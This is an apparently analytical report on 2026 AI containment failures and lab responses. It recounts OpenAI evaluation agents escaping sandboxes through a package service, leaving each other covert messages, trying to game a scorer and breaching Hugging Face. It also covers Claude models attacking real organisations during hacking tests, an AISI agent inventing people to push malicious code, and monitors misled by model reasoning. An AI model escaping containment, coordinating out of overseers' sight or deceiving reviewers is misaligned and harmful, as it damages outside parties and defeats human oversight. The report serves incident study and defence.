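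In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a scanner for third-party skills and plugins, which are packages that add instructions and tools to the agent. It checks a package whenever someone uploads or edits it. But according to Harmonic Security, the scanner is off by default and does not check MCP servers. It couldn't easily catch a changed remote tool anyway, because the provider changes the tool on its own servers and the customer uploads nothing to trigger a scan.

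The remaining option is to inspect what the tools return. Cowork sends tool calls through proxies that can do this before the results reach the model. Inspection adds delay and will miss some attacks. Anthropic still prefers it to checking logs later because, once a malicious result has misled the agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Isolation that shut out the security team

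Many companies run endpoint detection software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. The boundary that contained the agent also prevented this software from monitoring activity inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. Now that the tool servers run on the host, the security software can monitor them, but the VM no longer limits what they can do.

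A VM that nobody can see into may also be useful to an attacker who is already on the computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that some versions of Claude's desktop app started the VM without verifying the contents of its disk image, so an attacker could run altered software where endpoint tools don't normally monitor. Detection.FYI's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* provides an alert rule for such tampering, which it notes gives the attacker no new privileges. The rule works from the host by watching for other programs that modify the image, so a security team can use it without seeing inside the VM.

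Anthropic has since given business customers more visibility. They can run their own endpoint sensor inside the local VM, a feature in beta, and retrieve records of Cowork sessions from the previous 30 days. The sensor has to send its findings somewhere, so it probably adds another permitted destination that belongs in the threat model. Thirty days of records is also short, since a gap can go unnoticed for months, as Microsoft's did.

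### Back into a sandbox, in the cloud

Anthropic began moving Cowork to its own servers on 7 July 2026, about two weeks before Accomplish AI's disclosure. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported that tasks now ran in the cloud by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, the company removed the local option for new tasks on individual plans on 6 October. Team and Enterprise customers can still run Cowork locally.

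| Part of the agent | First design | After the moves | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | Local VM | User's computer | Cloud sandbox |
| Code that Claude writes | Local VM | Local VM | Cloud sandbox |
| Access to the user's folders | Through the local VM | Directly on the user's computer | Through the desktop app |
| Local tool servers | Local VM, where possible | User's computer | User's computer, through the desktop app |

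The control loop is now back in a sandbox with the code, and Cowork no longer has to start a VM on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session, with all outgoing traffic passing through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure. This setup should be stronger than the local fix for the file leak, whose proxy ran inside the VM, where an agent with full control might have interfered with it.

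Access to local files still depends on the desktop app's permission checks. Anthropic also warns that computer use, a feature that lets Claude click and type on the user's screen, isn't limited to the connected folders.

The move also introduces new assumptions. A customer's local files now pass through Anthropic's servers when the agent opens them, so their safety depends on the separation between customers. The customer's endpoint sensor doesn't work on those servers. Anthropic keeps the servers separate from its research systems, and the incidents reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) came from model tests, not from Cowork. Scheduled tasks now run even when the user's computer is off. Harmonic Security warns that hidden instructions in a data source could therefore take effect repeatedly while nobody is watching.

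## OpenAI's evaluation cluster, 2026: a package service inside the boundary

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They escaped through a service that OpenAI had installed so that sandboxes would not need to contact the internet. Agents had already taken control of this service in June, and OpenAI had rebuilt it and restarted the tests four days before the break-in.

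Most of the public record comes from the 37-page technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. OpenAI's shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds details about the restart. METR published an outside review the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

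### Why isolated sandboxes had a package service

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. Staff set network limits separately, and the limits varied by task. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could browse through a centrally controlled web cache.

Agents that write code often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI didn't want every container contacting those sites, so it hosted its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from the internet. This reduced the containers' direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable.

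OpenAI says its network controls addressed uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what each model did on the network. The list includes neither attacks on the package service nor agents using it to contact one another.

The statement "this sandbox has no internet access" was therefore true only if Artifactory would fetch nothing but packages. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch anything else had internet access, even though its container still had no direct connection.

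Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. Sharing a credential saves the work of issuing a new one for every container, but it makes a request harder to trace to a particular run. If one agent finds a way to turn the credential into administrator access, every other agent that shares it can do the same.

Agents could also write to Artifactory, and what they wrote stayed there after their containers were gone. Two runs could therefore pass data to each other with networking off, as with the invented shared cache. OpenAI doesn't explain why agents had write access. METR adds that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what other agents were installing even before any of them left a message.

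### Warnings in May and June

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | No response reported |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes there | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
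| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | Opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | | Brought a rebuilt service online and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face's systems | Did not know |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face |

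The message board began with broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet but could not open them without internet access. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there by accident. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a flaw, but by 26 May agents were exploiting one in Artifactory to reach the internet.

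The internal team's observation in late May was enough to show that the threat model was wrong. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom it told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

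OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Perhaps scanning looks normal during a test of hacking skill, although ExploitGym gives each agent a particular program to attack, and OpenAI's network was not a target. The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before and kept it for another week.

### The restart of 7 July

OpenAI's staff investigated properly only after the service failed. On 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control of Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog.

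The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It started empty, which erased the message board. OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on a talk by two of the company's researchers.

Much less is known about what OpenAI re-checked. Its timetable records that three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. It doesn't identify who made them, so they could have been tests by staff or attempts by agents in other runs. OpenAI also writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it doesn't say when, or whether the tests covered the package service.

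What OpenAI has described falls short of NIST's standard for verifying a control after a change. The new blocks were in place, and outside requests failed at least three times. But the desired outcome was that no agent could reach the internet by any route, and OpenAI has not described a test of that.

Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The earliest runs in METR's data had started about three hours before the agents reached the site. OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents at the time. A closely watched trial with a small share of them might have exposed the gap before the full launch, though fewer agents would probably have taken longer to find it.

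The rebuild fixed the flaw responders had found but kept the design. Artifactory still had its own internet connection, every agent could still contact it, and agents could still write to it. METR found that the new message board required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and OpenAI's timeline shows that agents could use it without logging in. Removing the shared credential therefore did nothing to prevent the new board.

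The research model that drove most of the attack was also the same. It had trained while the message board and the internet route were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Emptying the store deleted the messages but not anything the model had learned. It is hard to tell how much the training contributed. METR did not study it, and the agent that started the main new board seems to have worked out the idea over several hours, while stuck on a task it had concluded was impossible.

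By OpenAI's account, the people in charge of the response on 5 July also didn't know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. If the leaders had known, they would have had a good reason to ask whether agents could still write to the new service.

OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, what evidence they required, or whether anyone suggested waiting. It also does not say whether the leaders knew that agents had reached the internet in May. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

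A narrow view of the problem may have contributed. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If responders also saw the July outage mainly as a security issue, it made sense to patch the flaw and carry on. A team that saw it as evidence that the agents were persistently trying to get out would have expected them to look for another flaw.

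### Hugging Face's systems and a late alarm

After the restart, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running, and used it as a base for the attack.

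METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had found how to generate the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

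The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies exchanged information. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to connect them to Hugging Face.

The internal attack also showed the danger of a store that keeps data between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators.

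OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI has used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring, so the result may not show how well the monitors would catch something new.

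The company's response on 20 July was far stricter than its response two weeks earlier.

| | 5–7 July | From 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Resumed after the repairs | Blocked from running |
| Package service | Rebuilt, with some requests blocked | Access blocked, then the service removed from the research environment |
| Outbound network access | Artifactory still had an internet connection | All denied at first |
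| Sandbox type | No change reported | A microVM required for every run |
| Main research model | Back in use | Shut down by 25 July, with its weights locked away |

These later measures stopped research unrelated to ExploitGym, and a company could not reasonably do this after every outage. But by 5 July OpenAI had evidence that someone had taken control of a service connected to the internet, and its staff had already traced the activity to agents. It could at least have kept cybersecurity evaluations off until it had replaced or properly tested the service.

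OpenAI is still working out how far the activity spread. It had notified dozens of third parties by late September, according to a Newsroom America story, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The notices cover misaligned activity during training and evaluation in general, so the number of parties notified is not the number of victims of the July attack.

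### What outside reviewers examined and criticised

METR and Redwood Research had good access to the agents' behavior, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning. But OpenAI's safeguards and its response were outside the agreed scope, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes.

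As a result, no published outside review covers the restart decision. Legal inquiries may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early warnings "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its companion post says they "should have". The companion post's wording seems to fit the evidence better, since staff had seen prohibited internet access about six weeks before the restart.

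In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams called the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". He argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and should have watched for further attempts. Knowledge inside the company was more scattered than he suggests, but his criticism holds for the period after 5 July. By then the security team knew someone had compromised the service, and the repairs OpenAI reports include no new monitoring.

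Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI criticized the design, telling The Stack in July that the agents had no need for a caching proxy. They could have asked a person or another agent to put packages somewhere they could read but not write. This would have removed both the route to the internet and the shared space they could write to. It would also have slowed work that needs unusual packages, and OpenAI would have had to automate most approvals because people could not handle requests from tens of thousands of agents. A fixed set of approved packages would probably be enough for many evaluations.

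Keirstead also said there seemed to be no monitoring of the environment. OpenAI's later report shows that there was some, which produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The bigger weakness was how staff responded to the first alert.

The Stack also described a 1 July talk by OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj about the company's sandboxes. He recommended microVMs over containers and gVisor. This is good advice for isolating an agent from its host, but a microVM does little to protect an outside service that the agent is allowed to contact.

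Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic isolation failure, in which every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access. He notes that browser developers assume their sandboxes will eventually fail and add further defences. He is right about the design, but the models' abilities also mattered, because agents found several flaws that JFrog did not know about and regained internet access within hours of the restart.

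### No upgrade opened the gap

OpenAI does not attribute the incident to any upgrade. Its design deliberately gave agents a package service with its own internet connection. One of the flaws was in an old part of Artifactory kept for compatibility. OpenAI does not say which version it ran or when each flaw first appeared, so an earlier Artifactory update may have introduced one of them, but there is no published evidence of that.

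The models changed in May and June, when OpenAI began training several new research models in this environment. According to Willison's notes on the company's August talk, a new "highly persistent" model began training on 11 June with access to Artifactory and to the messages left by earlier models. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can use, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. This fits AISI's finding that agents escape weakened sandboxes more often when they have larger computing budgets.

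The test also gave agents a reason to keep trying. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

So the infrastructure remained much the same, but the assumptions behind it no longer held as models became more capable and persistent. A rule that required a review only after infrastructure changes would not have triggered one in May. A rule that required a review for new models might have helped, provided the reviewers looked at the package service as well as the model's scores.

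The July rebuild was different because it was an infrastructure change with a known date. The evaluations had stopped and staff had new evidence of what agents could do, so it was an unusually good time to revise the threat model.

In one part of the incident, the problem was a missing upgrade. On 19 July, agents took over a machine in OpenAI's research environment by exploiting a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel. Installing a security update promptly, if one was already available, would have prevented that step.

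### OpenAI's conclusion about security invariants

OpenAI concludes in its report that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," because production environments change quickly and people often open gaps by accident. Someone may make a mistake, or change a system without realising that it matters for security. Several seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. Groups of AI agents may then quickly exploit the lost protection.

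This is sound advice, but it describes a different kind of failure from the one in the rest of the report. OpenAI identifies no accidental change that opened the route through Artifactory. The advice fits Storm-0558 better, where Microsoft's shared key service became dangerous only after a later change to the mail system. In OpenAI's cluster, the sandboxes were probably never as isolated from the internet as staff believed, and repeated testing was needed because the models kept improving.

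OpenAI does address more capable attackers elsewhere in the report, warning organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It recommends several independent protections for each security goal, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. The container's network limits and the package service were not independent, because a flaw in the service was enough to get around the limits.

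OpenAI recommends that companies continuously use their own AI agents to attack their security invariants. Some invariants in this case didn't need an AI to test them. The simple test suggested for the shared cache, in which one run looks for a file that another has written, would probably have failed at any time since 20 April. Running it on 6 July might have shown that agents could still leave each other messages.

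Testing that no agent can reach the internet is harder. A script can try the known routes, but OpenAI's agents found new ones, so AI testers could add a lot. But a weaker model may miss routes that the model under evaluation would find. The most informative tester is the new model itself, which nobody should run in the environment until they have reason to trust the isolation. A lab could start with a copy of the environment that has no physical connection to the outside, and put a harmless server where the internet would be. If an agent reaches that server, the lab has found the gap without exposing anyone else. This takes extra hardware and time, and the copy has to match the real environment closely, including its package service. Even then, isolation alone may not be enough for the strongest models. OpenAI had reached that conclusion by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens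 model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

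## Anthropic and its testing partner, 2026: isolation that had not been verified

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet, but several of Anthropic's Claude models didn't, because their test environments had internet access that Anthropic didn't know about. In four incidents in the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations when they were supposed to be attacking fictional ones.

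### The prompt and the network

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, supplied the exercises in all four incidents and operated the environments, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure their full ability.

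Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but did not state which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the machines could in fact contact the internet. In the exercise given to Opus 4.7, Claude's own container had a direct connection, while in at least two others Claude reached the internet through other machines in the exercise.

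| Model | What happened in the exercise | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (1 run) | Claude accidentally cut off its target, then could not end the task | Claude gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 (4 runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Claude took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and, in one run, deleted a user account |
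| Mythos 5 (1 run) | Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry | 15 outside systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model (1 run) | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system |

The registry removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, which probably limited the harm.

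In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly been misled by the prompt, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew this assessment in September, after more analysis. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the original run, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During that run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

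The false sentence in the prompt still mattered because it gave the models a ready explanation for anything real they came across. But a correct prompt would not have reliably contained them either. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to stay within the named systems. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction given once at the start might have had little influence by the end.

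### How Anthropic found the incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Staff began on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs they reviewed. They notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

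The search missed one incident. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set of runs that had internet access, including the Opus 4.6 run from January. The earliest known incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, rather than the roughly three months that the July account implied.

Anthropic then ran a much wider scan, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). The scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

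The first search relied on Anthropic's knowledge of which runs could have had internet access, and that knowledge had turned out to be unreliable. The wider second scan had a better starting point because it looked for traces that contact with the internet leaves behind, regardless of what anyone believed about the environment. It found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but the people who designed it already knew what those incidents looked like. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In a separate review of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

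### What transcripts show and what they leave out

Neither company has described a configuration review that covered these connections before July. A reviewer could easily have approved them, because reviewers compare settings with what somebody intended, and Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests. An open connection in one of its environments would not necessarily look like a mistake. The transcript of a run contains both Anthropic's statement that there was no internet and a reply from a real website, so a reader can see the conflict without access to the network settings.

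However, a transcript search can only find connections that an agent used. If a sandbox had internet access for six months and no agent tried it, the transcripts would look the same as those from a properly isolated sandbox. The seven known runs are therefore a count of break-ins and provide little evidence of how many runs had an open connection. Transcripts can also omit traffic from programs left running in the background, so an operator would have to look for that traffic in network logs.

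An AI reviewer may misread the evidence even when it is in the transcript. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behavior, on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The opposite happened with the internal research model, where the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed and described the harm in its reasoning, and flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. It would make sense to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, though this roughly doubles the cost.

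Unwanted actions are especially hard to find in hacking tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* notes that the logs are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out, and existing monitoring tools flag most of these attacks. The unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

The searches depended on Anthropic still having the January transcripts in August. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft's logs did not go back far enough to date the start of the access.

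### An unexplained origin

The public accounts agree that the internet access was a mistake, but on little else about how it happened. In July, Anthropic attributed it to a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". In its September assessment, Anthropic called it a configuration error in the outermost layer of a third party's environment. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available" and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

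Perhaps Irregular ran some exercises with internet access for realism, and Anthropic wrongly thought its own were not among them. Irregular's word "unintentionally" counts against this, unless Irregular meant only that it hadn't intended access for these particular runs. Neither company has said what the setup documents specified or who was supposed to close the connection.

Neither mentions an upgrade, a migration or any other change that opened it. On the public evidence, the environments may never have been isolated. If so, no protection was lost, and a rule tied to infrastructure changes would not have triggered a review, just as it would not have for OpenAI's package service. A test before first use would have been enough, and so would a repeat test whenever a new model entered the environment, which happened several times between January and July.

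Irregular notes that someone may register a fictional company name as a real website after engineers have written it into an exercise. An evaluator could overlook this change, so Irregular now wants to recheck names before each run. In the Opus 4.7 case, though, it attributes the overlap to human oversight, because its background check missed a little-known domain.

The companies also disagree about how many scenarios were affected. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic reports that each of its incidents involved a different one. They may differ because Irregular's account concentrates on the exercise with the duplicated company name. Anthropic's version seems better supported, because the company has published separate, detailed descriptions of four exercises with different targets. Its version also suggests a more serious fault, since an error that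 affects several exercises probably comes from a shared template or working practice.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. A Meta spokesperson told CNN, in a report quoted by Willison (2026), that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its model internet access. Irregular emphasised to Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" and that there were no "current open issues". The first point is correct, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that says the same. But it does little to defend the environment, because a model that already has internet access does not need to escape.

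### One statement, two companies

Anthropic wrote the sentence about having no internet access, but whether it was true depended on the network, which Irregular ran. Either company could have tested it by trying to contact a harmless outside address from every machine in the exercise. This would have taken minutes, short enough to fit into the two or three days Irregular usually has to complete a round of tests. Checking only from Claude's own container might have missed routes through the other machines.

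The failure resembles the one at Microsoft, where the mail developers assumed that a shared library checked the scope of keys. Microsoft could have put one internal team in charge of that check. Two companies have to agree in advance who will do a check, and each can reasonably suppose that the other has done it. Anthropic had reason to suppose so because specialists had built the environment it was using, and Irregular had reason to because it was serving several labs whose tests used different settings.

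Other parts of the exercises were mismatched too. The research model's target machine was set to run for 24 hours, but the runs in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the January run, Claude tried to give up when it lost its target, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. Claude tried to give up seven more times. Researchers later replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, and the model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented some of the harm, even with the internet connection open.

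In April, Anthropic started a large effort to strengthen its defences, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It hasn't disclosed the sample size. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that went wrong.

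Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible for a lab, because the lab decides whether to run an unreleased model without its usual filters and knows the most about what that model can do. But the phrase describes what happened less well, because only Irregular was in a position to notice the same fault across several labs. The affected organisations had no part in the arrangement. Both companies have since added checks.

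### METR's investigation

By 9 September, METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial term of eight weeks. It had access to transcripts and to Anthropic employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

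By early December, METR had not published any findings on the incidents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR, working only from that document. METR also searched its own evaluations and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

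The investigation may establish how the models behaved more easily than how the connection came to be open. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions its own transcripts and staff, but not Irregular's network settings or change records. Investigators would probably need both to establish when each route first existed and whether anyone had ever closed it.

### The UK incident: internet access by design

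Agents behaved similarly in a UK government evaluation the same month, using a connection that staff had deliberately opened. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

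AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. A connection test before the runs would have confirmed the access AISI expected. But its judgment about risk was outdated. AISI had considered open access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

AISI also noticed much sooner. The behavior began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't built for the evaluation, and it worked partly because the agent had chosen a conspicuous route.

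The two cases call for different reviews. For the exercises Anthropic ran with Irregular, someone needed to check that the network matched its description. AISI's network already matched its description, so its staff needed to ask whether the access they had granted was still safe for each new model.

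## How AI labs and evaluators re-check containment since summer 2026

Between August and November 2026, several labs and government bodies published what they now do, or advise others to do, to keep AI test environments closed. Some of their checks run before every evaluation, some when an engineer changes the infrastructure, some at regular intervals and some only after an incident. The timing matters a lot for upgrades, because even a thorough check doesn't help if nothing prompts anyone to run it.

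### Checks before each evaluation

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with their hacking safeguards reduced. It asked all of these organisations to commit to the practices and says it also follows them internally. By default, a hacking evaluation runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

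A check like this would probably have prevented the break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's exercises, whichever company had left the connection open. It can also catch problems caused by upgrades without anyone having to recognise that a change affects security. If a network upgrade opens a route on Tuesday, the check before Wednesday's evaluation can find it. But one evaluation can include thousands of runs, and a change made partway through would go unchecked until the next evaluation.

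Anthropic doesn't specify how to verify the configuration. Reading the settings can miss a route out of the sandbox, so evaluators should also try to contact an outside address from inside it, as Anthropic or Irregular could have done. They should also test the permitted connection. In Claude Cowork, files leaked through Anthropic's own API because the address used to call the model also accepted uploads, so evaluators should confirm that the sandbox can use the API only to call the model.

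The default also rules out OpenAI's earlier arrangement, in which sandboxes fetched packages from a service with its own internet connection. It doesn't rule out the hypothetical shared cache, because a disk that keeps one run's files for the next is neither an outside connection nor a key. An evaluator who checked only Anthropic's list would approve that cache.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to write limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A claim about the network may be wrong from the start, as it was in the Claude incidents, or become wrong after an upgrade, while an instruction applies whatever the network allows. An instruction doesn't enforce the limit, though, and in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns.

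Some tests need internet access. For unreleased models, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its permitted scope. Because access depends on this monitoring, they should also reconsider access when an upgrade affects the monitor. Anthropic's practices don't mention this case.

### Asking the model to escape

Before an engagement, Anthropic wants evaluators to have the model under test attack its own sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends running this test at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs, which give a model many chances to find a rare weakness.

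Using the same model avoids the blind spots of a weaker tester, but the method depends partly on the model reporting its findings honestly. If it found a way out and didn't report it, the sandbox would appear to pass, so the supervisors need their own record of what left the sandbox.

The second sandbox can also hide a fault. Anthropic traced the internet access in its incidents to the outermost layer of a third party's environment. If evaluators add the second sandbox for the escape test and remove it for the real evaluation, they haven't tested the layer that is outermost in the real evaluation. They would have to rely on the check before each evaluation to cover that layer.

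Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. OpenAI's first known case of this kind, in May, began when an agent couldn't open the files it needed without internet access. Tightening a sandbox can make tasks unsolvable, so a team that removes a package service for security should check that its tasks still work. Otherwise, it may give agents a new reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

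Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. After the incidents, it moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and began asking unreleased models to escape its virtual machines. It hasn't reported how those attempts went. It also scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no runs inside its own sandbox software in which a model broke the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources.

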